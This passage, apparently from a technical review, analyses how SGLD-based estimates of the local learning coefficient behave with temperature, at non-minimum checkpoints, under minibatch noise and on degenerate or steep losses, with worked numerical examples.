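The definition of the effective distribution starts with a matrix of the probabilities of each continuation y after each context x. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, or modes, each with a singular value that gives its strength. In the Pile, a large collection of text, one strong mode links the word "to" with contexts such as "in response" and "in order". If a context x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode, whose singular value is the square root of the probability of x, so rare pairs of this kind are weak modes. The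 effective distribution is the closest distribution to the true one that uses only the modes above a chosen cutoff.

The argument then compares two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same injected noise. One chain uses the loss on the true distribution, and the other uses the loss on the effective distribution. It rests on two assumptions about the region the chains visit:

- The gradients of the two losses differ by less than A.
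- The losses themselves differ by less than B.

Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, which limits the curvature. In each step, the difference in gradients can push the chains apart by at most (ε/2)·nβA. Curvature can stretch the existing distance by a fraction (ε/2)·nβM, and the tether shrinks it by a fraction (ε/2)·γ. If γ is greater than nβM, the shrinking wins, and the chains stay within A/(γ/(nβ) − M) of each other. If the loss changes by at most Q per unit of distance, the two estimates differ by at most

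nβ·Q·A/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

This holds with high probability when the step size is constant and sufficiently small, and the datasets and batches are large enough. Chen and Murfet acknowledge that the need for large batches is a weakness, since SGLD normally uses small ones.

For their Pythia-6.9B settings, the tether condition requires M to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a small ResNet whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was 150. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which they consider feasible. They take Q to be below 10, based on gradient norms from training large language models. With Q = 10 and M = 10, the bound at the original settings is 5A + 20B, so A = 0.1 and B = 0.025, for instance, would keep the two estimates within 1 of each other.

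Nobody has shown that A and B are this small in a real model. Chen and Murfet argue that a network with limited capacity has little gradient for learning patterns beyond that capacity, and that networks tend to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. Their argument for a small B is more delicate and treats the weak modes as isolated pairs of the kind described above.

The theorem's requirement that γ exceed nβM is a more serious limitation, because it makes the tether stiffer than the data term in every direction. By the shrinkage formula from the previous section, every quadratic direction then contributes less than half of what it should, so the theorem covers only estimates that the tether has distorted. For the deep linear networks, with γ = 1 and nβ = 72,400, the condition would require M to be below 1.4×10⁻⁵.

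The condition is strict because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the loss curves downwards and drives the chains apart. In a quadratic well with curvature h, the loss gradient pulls the chains together, and a constant gradient difference A moves their centres only nβA/(nβh + γ) apart, with no condition needed on the tether. The general idea may therefore hold well outside the theorem's conditions.

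The shrinkage formula gives a simpler version of it. Suppose a pattern occurs in a fraction p of the examples, and a direction in parameter space affects only the predictions for that pattern. If the curvature on those examples alone is 1, the curvature of the whole loss is p. With γ = 1, the direction makes half its full contribution when p = 1/(nβ). That is one example in 30 at nβ = 30, and one in 72,400 at the standard temperature for a million examples.

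Chen and Murfet describe β as controlling the resolution of the measurement. In their bound, a larger β requires smaller A and B, which moves the cutoff to include weaker modes. In the toy calculation the threshold is γ/(nβ), so strengthening the tether (raising γ) hides rare patterns, as raising the temperature (lowering β) does.

### What a temperature sweep can show

If the level of precision matters, we should estimate the coefficient at several values of nβ. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* that any interpretation of a network, including the local learning coefficient, needs a stated level of precision. The standard temperature depends only on dataset size and accounts only for sampling noise, although networks have other sources of imprecision. Vaintrob suggests setting the temperature using the gap in loss between the model and a much better one. For a gap of 0.5 and an estimate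 of 1,000, nβ would be 1,000/0.5 = 2,000. Since the estimate itself depends on nβ, finding this value takes some trial and error.

Vaintrob expects a sweep to produce flat stretches separated by jumps. *The generalization phase diagram* gives the example of a program that checks ten-letter strings for forbidden prefixes. Here n is the size of the alphabet, and there is one forbidden prefix of one letter, n of two letters, n² of three letters, and so on. The prefixes of each length account for the same share of all strings, 1/n, but storing them takes n times as much space with each added letter. As we allow more error, the smallest program drops the longest prefixes first, so its size falls in steps.

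According to *Memorization-generalization in practice*, raising the temperature should similarly destroy the mechanisms in a network that reduce the loss least relative to their complexity. Vaintrob reports in *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* that experiments with Nina Panickssery on modular addition closely matched this picture. The post's predictions for several other tasks, including prefix matching, were still untested.

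A reader of *Memorization-generalization in practice* objected that changing the temperature only rescales the loss, which doesn't affect the coefficient. This is true of λ itself, since it is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero. An estimate at finite nβ can still change, as a simple example shows. Suppose a minimum has 100 directions with curvature 1 and 1,000 with curvature 10⁻⁶, so that λ = 550. With γ = 1 and exact samples, the estimates are:

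| nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 10² | 50 |
| 10³ | 50 |
| 10⁴ | 55 |
| 72,400 | 84 |
| 10⁶ | 300 |
| 10⁸ | 545 |

A sweep from 10² to 10⁴ would show a convincing plateau at 50, which is the coefficient the loss would have without its 1,000 nearly flat directions. The standard temperature for a million examples falls on the slope between the two plateaus, where the estimate matches neither value. A plateau is therefore evidence of a stable exponent over the tolerances we tested, but it can't rule out another one at smaller tolerances.

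If the estimate grows in proportion to nβ, the average rise in the loss is constant. Then the tether or the chain length determines where the samples go, and the loss has little influence. Changing nβ also changes how stiff each direction is, so the step size and chain length need to be rechecked at each temperature.

Published sweeps have mostly been used to find settings at which the sampler works. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* varied ε and nβ together on a few checkpoints and looked for ranges where the estimate didn't depend on ε. It chose nβ = 30 and ε = 5×10⁻⁵, and ran eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. A plateau in ε shows that the sampler is stable at that temperature, but the estimate could still differ at another temperature. At these settings, a quadratic direction with curvature 0.01 contributes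 only about 5 percent of its full amount. Chen and Murfet noted in 2025 that studies of transformers had hardly examined the effect of β beyond choosing a setting.

Without a plateau in nβ, it is hard to justify calling the result an estimate of λ, because λ is the exponent in a limit that the measurements do not appear to approach. If the samples are accurate, the result is still the rate at which −log Z rises with log(nβ), as in the calculation that led to the estimator. Here Z is the integral of exp(−nβ(L_n(w) − L_n(w*))) weighted by the tether. Integrating the estimates over a range of log(nβ) gives the change in −log Z across that range, even if the estimates vary. A name such as "learning coefficient at nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01" would be more accurate and would discourage comparisons between estimates at different temperatures.

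## Starting points that are not minima

The local learning coefficient is always positive, but an estimate of it is negative if the samples have a lower average loss than w*. This can't happen if w* is the lowest point in the region that the sampler explores. But researchers often apply the estimator to checkpoints from the middle of training, where the loss still slopes downwards. The sampler follows the same gradient as the optimizer, so it can move from these checkpoints to points with lower loss.

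### A loss that only slopes

Cai works out the extreme case, in which the loss around the checkpoint has gradient g and no curvature. If x = w − w* is the displacement, the loss changes by g·x, and the tethered density is proportional to

exp(−nβ·g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²).

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction, centred at −(nβ/γ)g. The samples therefore sit downhill of the checkpoint, where the loss is lower by nβ‖g‖²/γ on average. Multiplying by nβ gives

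λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With a million examples (nβ ≈ 72,400), γ = 1 and a gradient of norm 0.001, the estimate is about −5,200, which requires the loss to fall by only 0.07.

A real chain may end far from this value. After t steps, the centre of the samples has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−εγt/2) of the distance to its long-run position, or about εγt/2 when the tether is weak. The γ then cancels, leaving an estimate of about −(nβ)²‖g‖²·εt/2. For 50,000 steps at ε = 2×10⁻⁸, averaging over the last tenth gives about −2.5. Neither this estimate nor the long-run value is a learning coefficient, because a sloping plane has no minimum.

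### Slope and curvature together

Along a direction with slope g and curvature h, the lowest loss is g²/(2h) below the loss at the checkpoint. If the tether is weak and the chain is long, the samples settle around that lower point. Cai's formulas for a quadratic loss then reduce to

λ̂ ≈ λ − nβ·(L_n(w*) − L_min),

where L_min is the loss at the nearby minimum and λ is the coefficient there. At nβ = 72,400, a checkpoint only 0.01 above the minimum loses 724 from its estimate. If λ is 1,000, the estimate turns negative once the gap exceeds 0.014.

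In a shorter chain, the sign depends on how fast the injected noise raises the loss and how fast the slope lowers it. In the first few steps, the expected loss changes by (ε/2)·(tr H − nβ‖g‖²) per step, where tr H is the sum of the curvatures. Directions with high curvature soon reach their full contribution, but a slope along a direction with little curvature keeps lowering the loss.

Suppose 2,000 directions have curvature 1, so that λ = 1,000, and the loss also has a slope of 0.01 along a flat direction. With the same nβ, γ and ε as above, the expected estimates are:

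| Steps | From the curved directions | From the slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 999 | −25 | 974 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | −249 | 751 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | −995 | 5 |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | −2,484 | −1,484 |

When a chain starts at a minimum, running it longer usually fixes an unreliable estimate. In this case the starting point is not a minimum, so a longer chain makes the estimate worse, and the loss trace would take around 100 million steps to level off.

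### Reading a curve over training

Gradients often shrink during training, and the slope term shrinks with their square. If the slope in this example fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the 50,000-step estimate would rise from 751 to 998, even though the curvature stayed the same. An estimate that rises over training may therefore reflect only shrinking gradients. A positive estimate also doesn't show that the checkpoint is near a minimum, because the chain may have been too short for the slope to make the estimate negative.

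It helps to compute the slope term separately at each checkpoint. Cai records the gradient of the full training loss to do this, because batch noise inflates the squared norm of a minibatch gradient. This check misses saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some directions. A direction with curvature −h contributes −½·nβh/(γ − nβh) if the tether is stiff enough to hold the samples (γ > nβh). Otherwise, the chain moves downhill until the shape of the loss changes.

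The slope term depends on the square of nβ, so it is much smaller when nβ is low. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used nβ = 30, which with its other settings gives a slope term of about −73‖g‖². The settings for the largest deep linear networks give about −2.5 million·‖g‖². A gradient of norm 0.1 would lower the estimate by about 0.7 in the first case and 25,000 in the second, if the loss could fall that far. The small slope term at low nβ may partly explain why transformers often give positive estimates in mid-training. Another explanation, from Chen and Murfet, is that the estimate describes a simplified data distribution, for which the checkpoint may be closer to a minimum.

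### Which loss to subtract

The formula subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, but away from a minimum that loss is too high. Cai compared three reference losses on the same samples, using the five MNIST networks from the tether experiments and nβ = 10,000:

- the loss at the checkpoint
- the lowest loss on the chain's own path
- the lowest loss on the path of a chain started from the final network

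In the table, the average loss of the samples is the training loss plus the checkpoint-based estimate divided by 10,000.

| Epoch | Training loss | Average loss of samples | Estimate from checkpoint | Estimate from path minimum | Estimate from final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 0.751 | −15,513 | 319 | 7,069 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.477 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,322 |
| 9 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 15 | 184 | 1,924 |
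| 40 | 0.070 | 0.095 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

Starting from the untrained network, the sampler lowered the loss to 0.751, below the 0.793 reached after the first epoch of ordinary training. The resulting estimate of −15,513 mostly measures how much the sampler trained the network.

Subtracting the lowest loss on the path ensures that the estimate is never negative, but the estimate then measures the spread of the losses, which grows like √λ, rather than λ itself. For example, at an ordinary minimum with λ = 1,000, nβ times the excess loss averages 1,000, but the lowest of 1,000 independent samples would be about 900, so the estimate would be about 100.

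Noise in the loss also lowers the path minimum. For the loss w², where λ = 1/2, Cai got an estimate of 11.0 using this minimum as the reference. Each recorded loss had a random error of only 0.00025, but the lowest of 70,000 was about 0.001 too low, and the estimate multiplies this error by nβ, which was 10,000.

When the final network is the reference, the same loss is subtracted at every checkpoint. The estimate is the average loss of the samples minus that constant, multiplied by nβ, so its fall from 7,069 to 91 largely repeats the training curve. We also can't calculate it until training has finished.

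Between epochs 40 and 100, the checkpoint-based estimate rose by 121 on average, while the other two fell by 26 and 412. With each reference, the estimate moved in the same direction in all five networks, so the networks seem to become more or less complex depending on which reference is used.

The correct reference would be the loss at the nearby minimum, which is unknown. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so this loss lies between zero and the checkpoint's loss. With the correct reference, the estimate would be between 253 and 949 at epoch 40, and between 373 and 536 at epoch 100. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell whether the estimate rose or fell. Cai's noise-corrected variance estimator needs no reference loss, but on a pure slope it gives +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is no closer to a learning coefficient.

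### Chains that leave a minimum

An estimate can also turn negative at a true local minimum if the chain escapes to a region with lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such escapes in a small network that compresses its inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Training passes near several critical points, where the gradient is zero. The researchers couldn't predict which critical points a training run would pass near, so they used the same sampler settings throughout. Chains that started at critical points with high loss sometimes dropped to others with lower loss, which produced negative estimates.

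To estimate the coefficients of individual critical points, the researchers chose step sizes by hand for each group of points with similar loss. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each point and discarded any chain with more than 5 percent of its samples below the starting loss. The estimates for low-loss points were close to the theoretical values, and the order of the estimates agreed with theory.

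This rule needs an accurate loss for each sample. If losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, the loss on a batch of 500 has a standard error of about 0.045. If the true rise is 0.014, nearly 40 percent of the recorded losses will be below the starting loss even if the chain never leaves the minimum.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* recommends plotting the running estimate against the number of steps, both for each chain and averaged over chains. An escape typically appears as a drop after the estimate has risen or levelled off.

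Small coefficients are especially sensitive to errors in the reference loss. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 147 ± 2 for one block of a network, but a negative estimate for a single dead unit, for which no sampler settings worked. A single quadratic direction contributes only 1/2 to the coefficient, so at nβ = 72,400 an error of 0.000007 in the reference loss is enough to cancel it.

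### What the remedies cost

For negative estimates, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger tether. Smaller steps and shorter chains have the same effect on the slope term, which depends on the product εt. In the example with 2,000 curved directions, halving the chain from 50,000 to 25,000 steps halves the slope term to −124 and barely changes the curved directions' contribution, since they equilibrate quickly. If their curvature were 0.001 instead of 1, they would contribute only 66 after 50,000 steps and 34 after 25,000. The shorter chain would then halve the estimate from −183 to −91 without making it a better estimate of the true coefficient.

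A stronger tether works for chains of any length. In this example, γ would have to be at least 5,200 to keep the slope term above −100 at equilibrium. At that value, directions with curvature 1 would still make 93 percent of their full contribution, but directions with curvature 0.01 would make only 12 percent. Smaller steps can also guard against escapes by preventing jumps caused by numerical error, but the chain then needs more steps to explore the same region.

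Discarding negative runs biases the average upwards. If the estimates at some checkpoint scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 50, the positive ones average about 40. Lau and colleagues removed so few ResNet18 runs that the effect was probably small. In mid-training, though, most estimates can be negative, and discarding them would remove most of the early part of the curve. Cai leaves the negative averages for epochs 1 to 8 off a logarithmic plot but prints them in a table.

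### Making the checkpoint a minimum

Another approach is to change the loss so that the checkpoint becomes a minimum. Furman and Lau did this to follow deep linear networks through training, replacing the labels with the checkpoint's own outputs. The checkpoint then fits every example perfectly, so its loss is zero and no SGLD sample can have a lower loss. The networks had five inputs and five outputs and were learning a rank-5 linear map. Training paused near a series of saddle points, and the rank of the networks' map increased from each saddle point to the next. The estimated learning coefficient rose each time the training loss on the original labels dropped.

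*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* does something similar for Pythia-1B at 154 training checkpoints. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and the perturbed model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero at the checkpoint.

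The drawback is that the estimate no longer depends on the real labels. It describes how many ways the parameters can change without changing the network's current function, whether or not that function is any good. This may be more useful to know about a checkpoint in mid-training, but the resulting coefficient doesn't belong in the free energy for the real data. The sampler settings also affect the estimate. Furman and Lau's chains had only 100 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 examples and β = 1/log n, only directions with curvature above about 28 would come within 5 percent of their full contribution.

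### Using the training data twice

Even for a fully trained network, the estimator uses the same examples the network was trained on. To test whether this matters, Lau and colleagues trained deep linear networks for 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent and estimated the coefficient at the resulting parameters. These estimates were about as accurate as those at the true parameters.

This experiment shows that the optimizer got close enough to a minimum, but it provides little evidence about overfitting. The labels had no noise, and there were at least 100,000 examples for at most 3,000 inputs. A linear network that fits all the examples exactly must compute the true map, so the training loss and the population loss have the same global minima. A network that has memorized noisy labels could behave differently.

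We could use fresh data for the estimate, as Lau and colleagues did with a validation set for their small language model. But the trained parameter is not a minimum of the validation loss, so the loss again has a slope there. At an ordinary minimum, if the model can represent the truth and the validation set is much smaller than the training set, the slope lowers the estimate by a fraction of about 1/log n, where n is the size of the validation set, or 11 percent for 10,000 examples. Overfitting would make this error larger. Their language model had less opportunity to memorize its training data because it saw the data only once.

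Regularization can also leave a nonzero gradient at the starting point. In some ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues trained with a penalty of α‖w‖² but left it out of the loss used for sampling. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of the sampling loss is −2αw, which is zero only if all the weights are zero. With their sampler settings, a gradient of norm 0.5 would lower the estimate by about 250. They found lower estimates with stronger regularization, and the leftover gradient could account for some of that effect.

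## Bias and convergence near degenerate minima

Even if w* is a true minimum, the estimator relies on SGLD to sample from the tethered density, and no known theorem guarantees this for a deep network. The standard theorems require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, which is not true for deep linear networks with two or more layers. When the gradient grows faster than linearly, a chain with a fixed step size eventually diverges, though this may take far longer than any practical run.

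### What a guarantee would look like

Zhang, Akyildiz and colleagues, in *Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions*, prove a typical result. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. In our notation, after t steps the distance between the distribution of w_t and the target is at most

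A·e^(−cεt) + B·√ε,

where A, B and c don't depend on ε or t. The first term comes from the starting point and fades as the chain runs. The second is a bias that remains however long we wait, and halving it takes a step size four times smaller.

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin, 2026) states that the usual proof technique also gives a bound of order √ε for the part of the bias due to minibatches. This bound can be pessimistic, because in a quadratic well batch noise raises the variance of the samples by an amount proportional to ε, so the distance to the target shrinks in proportion to ε.

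If the loss changes by at most Q per unit of distance, samples within a distance D of the target give an estimate within nβ·Q·D of the correct one. With nβ = 72,400 and Q = 1, D must be below 0.000014 to keep the error below 1. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also requires a number of steps that grows exponentially with both the number of parameters and nβ. They expect such slow convergence only in contrived examples, but we can't use the theorem to decide how long to run a chain for a network with millions of parameters.

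Their theorem has two main conditions. Far from the origin, the gradient must push the chain back inwards. For deep linear networks, the Gaussian tether takes care of this. The gradient must also be globally Lipschitz, which means that for some constant α and all parameters w and v,

‖∇U(w) − ∇U(v)‖ ≤ α‖w − v‖,

where U is nβL_n plus the tether term. This limits the curvature everywhere and stops the gradient from growing faster than linearly. The "local conditions" in the paper's title let the constant differ between training examples, but the average gradient still has to be globally Lipschitz.

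Hitchcock and Hoogland find the same restriction in other theorems about SGLD. Some replace the Lipschitz condition with a Lyapunov function, a function F(w) ≥ 1 that bounds how far the chain can stray. F must have bounded second derivatives and satisfy ‖∇F‖² + ‖∇U‖² ≤ C′F for some constant C′. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so ‖∇U‖ can again grow at most linearly.

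### Why deep linear networks fail the conditions

In a deep linear network with N layers, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a polynomial of degree N in the weights, so the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution.

In a network with N layers and one weight per layer, the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂⋯w_N − b)², where b is the correct product. If all the weights equal w, the gradient grows like w^(2N−1) for large w. This growth is linear for N = 1, cubic for N = 2 and of degree 79 for N = 40, so both conditions fail when N > 1.

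The steepness of the loss far from the minimum violates the theorems' conditions, although Hitchcock and Hoogland present this as a conflict between the theorems and degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴/(1 + w²) has a degenerate minimum at zero with λ = 1/4, but its gradient is globally Lipschitz because its second derivative always lies between 0 and 2.5. The loss w² + w⁴ has a nondegenerate minimum, but its gradient is not globally Lipschitz. Deep linear networks have both problems because multiplying weights produces both flat valleys and steep walls.

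### Divergence on a quartic loss

The loss w⁴ shows what goes wrong. Ignoring the noise and the tether, one SGLD step gives

w − (ε/2)·nβ·4w³ = w·(1 − 2εnβw²).

The new position is farther from zero than the old one if 2εnβw² exceeds 2, that is, if w² > 1/(εnβ). For the largest deep linear networks, with ε = 2×10⁻⁸ and nβ = 72,400, this happens beyond about w = 26. A chain at w = 37 moves to roughly −110, then 3,700, then −150 million, and by the fifth step its position is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. A tether can't stop this, because the inward pull is already too strong.

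Samples from the correct density stay far from the threshold of 26, with about 93 percent of them within 0.06 of zero. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every step has some chance of pushing the chain past the threshold, and a chain run forever will eventually diverge. A smaller ε moves the threshold outwards but doesn't remove it. The chain therefore has no long-run distribution to which a global convergence theorem could apply.

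According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie found in 1996 that full-gradient Langevin sampling fails to converge for a class of polynomial log densities with degenerate critical points. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, show that averages can diverge even over a fixed stretch of time. Their main example is Langevin dynamics for the density exp(−x⁴/2), simulated for a fixed time with ever smaller steps. Each simulated path converges to the true one, yet the simulated mean squared position goes to infinity. The runs that blow up become exponentially rare, but their positions grow fast enough to dominate the average.

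Some of their simulations also gave finite but wrong results. They used a similar equation in which the noise grows with the position, and averaged 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps in each simulation. At one noise level, five of ten simulations returned NaN, and the other five gave mean squares between 0.51 and 0.55, when the exact value was 1.54. SGLD's injected noise doesn't grow with position, although its batch noise can, and either way getting a finite estimate is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

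### Why short chains usually survive

Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009), in *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients*, explain why simulations of the quartic example still work. They average N² independent runs of N steps each and prove that this average converges to the right value with probability 1 as N grows. The theoretical mean tends to infinity because of runs so rare that a sample of N² almost never includes one. With 512 steps and about 262,000 runs, they estimated a mean square of 0.4537, compared with 0.4529 from a much finer simulation.

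Their proof compares the chain with the running sum of its noise. On a quartic loss, a chain that starts at zero can't cross the threshold unless that sum reaches at least half the threshold. At the settings above, half the threshold is 13, and the sum over 50,000 steps has a standard deviation of 0.03. Divergence would therefore require the sum to move more than 400 standard deviations from zero.

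We can apply the same idea to other losses by replacing the loss outside a large ball around w* with one that grows quadratically. The gradient is then globally Lipschitz, and a chain on the new loss takes the same steps as one on the original loss until it leaves the ball. If the chain is very unlikely to leave, the original loss's steep growth outside the ball doesn't matter. This removes the objection based on growth at infinity, but it doesn't show that the chain samples the inside of the ball correctly in the steps available. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem. They single out one local analysis of SGLD, from 2017, which covers how the chain finds and escapes minima during optimization.

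The margin is also much smaller in some networks than on w⁴. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the best average accuracy, so those chains must have been able to reach steep regions. Discarding such chains has some theoretical support. Hutzenthaler and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Milstein and Tretyakov, who recovered convergence by discarding every path that left a sufficiently large sphere. But that result concerns the limit of small steps, where such paths become rare, so it doesn't justify discarding a large share of the chains at a fixed step size.

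### Bias from minibatches

Batch noise can bias the estimate even if the chain never comes close to diverging. Let C be the variance, across training examples, of the gradient of the loss along some direction, and let m be the batch size. The scaled-up batch gradient then has variance (nβ)²C/m, so by the earlier formula the variance of the batch noise relative to the injected noise is

ε(nβ)²C/(4m).

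In a quadratic direction, the contribution to the estimate rises by the same ratio, apart from a small error due to the finite step. With batches of 500 and C = 1, the step sizes Lau and colleagues chose for deep linear networks would give an increase of 2 percent for the smallest networks and up to 26 percent for those with about 100,000 parameters. However, the actual C was close to zero near w* because their labels had no noise. At nβ = 30 and ε = 5×10⁻⁵, which others used for in-context regression transformers, batches of 500 would give an increase of only about 0.002 percent.

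The effect on degenerate directions depends on why they are flat. If moving in a direction doesn't change the network's output, as with a rescaling symmetry, no example has a gradient along it and C is zero. If the model matches the true distribution, C is also zero in degenerate directions at w* and small nearby. In the earlier regression example, where the model predicts w²x and the labels are pure noise, C is about 4w², which is only about 0.007 for typical samples at nβ = 72,400.

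On real data, a direction can also be flat because the gradients of different examples cancel. Batch noise then makes the chain drift farther than the injected noise alone would. The condition of relatively finite variance excludes this case, so the sampler and the theorem behind the estimator can fail for the same reason.

The bias from batch noise gets worse with more data if the step size shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, as is common in Bayesian applications of SGLD. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyze this case for losses with a single, well-curved minimum. As n grows, the true posterior's variance shrinks as 1/n. The full-gradient sampler's distribution narrows with it, but SGLD's long-run variance stays above a positive constant. In the limit, SGLD behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because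 the batch noise becomes much larger than the injected noise.

In a two-parameter logistic regression on n examples, with n up to 100,000, the mean of the full-gradient samples approached the best-fitting parameter at a rate of 1/n. SGLD's distance from that parameter levelled off.

We can use the ratio above to calculate this effect on the LLC estimate. Suppose we hold ε·nβ at its value for the largest deep linear networks, with batches of 500 and C = 1 in a direction of curvature 1. The direction contributes 0.53 to the estimate at a million examples, close to the correct ½, but about 2.5 at 100 million. Brosse and colleagues note that we can avoid this by shrinking the step size faster or enlarging the batches. If the step size falls like n^(−a) and the batch size grows like n^b, then a + b should equal 2, which also keeps n²ε/m constant.

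They recommend another remedy, which subtracts the gradient at a fixed reference point, computed on the same batch:

∇L_m(w) − ∇L_m(w*).

Near w*, the batch gradients at w and w* are similar, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the batch noise. Under the assumptions of the proofs, this sampler is about as accurate as one that uses the full gradient, and it needs much less computation for large datasets. It suits LLC estimation because we already have w* and want to stay near it, though each step needs two batch gradients instead of one. If w* isn't a minimum of the training loss, we also have to add back the full gradient at w*. Otherwise the chain samples from a loss with the slope at w* removed. The proofs assume strong convexity, which rules out degenerate minima, but the cancellation requires only that the gradients of individual examples change little between w* and w.

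### Moving along a smooth valley

Three recent papers study Langevin dynamics when the minima form one connected set or several separate sets. All three analyze the process in continuous time with exact gradients, so their results on where it goes and how long it takes do not include the errors that finite steps and batch noise add.

Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, consider a set of minima that forms a smooth, closed surface, such as a circle or a sphere. They prove a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function f by its average squared slope:

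Var(f) ≤ E[‖∇f‖²]/ρ.

A larger ρ means the chain loses its dependence on its starting point sooner. For large nβ, ρ has a lower bound that depends on the shape of the surface but not on nβ.

SGLD therefore takes on the order of 1/(ερ) steps to equilibrate. For a circle of radius R, that is about R²/ε steps, the time a random walk takes to get around it. With R = 1 and ε = 2×10⁻⁸, the chain would take about 50 million steps, 1,000 times as many as Lau and colleagues used.

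The chain doesn't have to travel all the way around the valley to estimate the LLC, because every point on the valley floor has the same coefficient, half the number of directions in which the loss rises. A short chain can give an accurate estimate if it equilibrates across the valley, even if it hardly moves along it.

The theorem excludes the cases that motivate the LLC in the first place. It requires a constant ν > 0 such that, near the minima,

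‖∇L‖² ≥ ν·(L − L_min).

For w², the left side is 4w², and the condition holds with ν = 4. For w⁴, the left side is 16w⁶, which is much smaller than w⁴ near zero, so no ν works. The surface must also be compact and can't cross itself. This rules out the cross where w₁²w₂⁴ = 0 and the infinitely long curve ab = 1, which is the set of minima of a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer.

### Drifting towards more degenerate minima

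Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, allows the minima to form any set that an analytic loss can produce. As nβ grows, a chain that starts at a minimum stays closer to this set. Larsson divides the set into regions with the same coefficient and multiplicity, and derives how the chain should move within each. The chain drifts towards regions with smaller coefficients or, if the coefficients are equal, higher multiplicities. This drift becomes arbitrarily strong close to such a region.

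On the cross, this process moves the chain away from the point we want to measure. Suppose the chain starts at (0, ½), where λ = 1/2. The loss is zero all along the w₂-axis, but the valley widens towards the origin because the coefficient of w₁² is w₂⁴. Whenever noise pushes the chain off the axis, the gradient step also has a component towards the origin. In our units, Larsson's formula gives an average drift of −1/w₂. The chain takes an average of 0.25/ε steps to reach the origin, or 12.5 million at ε = 2×10⁻⁸. It then moves onto the w₁-axis, where λ = 1/4, and in the limit of large nβ it never returns.

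In 50,000 steps, the pull moves the chain by about 0.002, compared with a random drift of 0.03, so it hardly affects a short chain. Larsson also considers weight decay, which pulls the chain towards zero as our tether pulls it towards w*. Weight decay adds a drift along the valley, but the chain still can't leave the more degenerate region in the limit. This agrees with the earlier calculation that, for any fixed γ, the tethered estimate on the cross eventually tends to 1/4.

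So far, this only describes the likely limit. Larsson doesn't prove that the Langevin process converges to it, or that the motions in the separate regions join into one process. The theory also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is generally untrue of batch noise, and that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. It uses the minima of the training loss, whose learning coefficients may differ from those of the population loss's minima.

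### Escaping to another well

If the minima form separate wells, the chain has to cross a barrier to get from one to the other. Wang and Zhu calculate how long this takes on average when both wells have the same minimum loss and the lowest route between them passes through a single ordinary saddle point. Let h be the height of the saddle above the minima. Converted to SGLD steps, the mean escape time for large nβ is proportional to

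(1/ε)·(nβ)^(d/2−λ−1)·(log nβ)^(m−1)·e^(nβh),

where λ and m are now the coefficient and multiplicity of the well in which the chain starts.

The exponential factor usually matters most. A barrier of 0.001 multiplies the escape time by about 10³¹ at nβ = 72,400, but lengthens it by only 3 percent at nβ = 30. Low values of nβ, which are common for transformers, therefore make it much easier for a chain to cross into a neighbouring well.

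The chain also stays longer in a well with a smaller learning coefficient λ, because such a well holds more low-loss volume behind the same exit. If two wells have the same barrier and their coefficients differ by 1, their escape times differ by a factor of nβ, up to constants. It should therefore be easiest to keep a sampler in highly degenerate wells.

We can't use the formula to choose a chain length for a real network. It holds in the limit of large nβ for a fixed loss on a compact, periodic parameter space, and doesn't specify how large nβ has to be when there are millions of parameters. Wang and Zhu also point out that a mean escape time doesn't determine the probability of escaping within a given number of steps. The theorem requires both wells to have the same minimum loss, so it doesn't cover the escapes that produce negative estimates, in which the chain finds a lower loss than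 at w*.

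## Tests against models with known coefficients

Two samplers can agree and both be wrong, so a stronger test needs a model whose exact coefficient we know. Researchers began with two-parameter models, then moved to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where a formula gives the exact coefficient.
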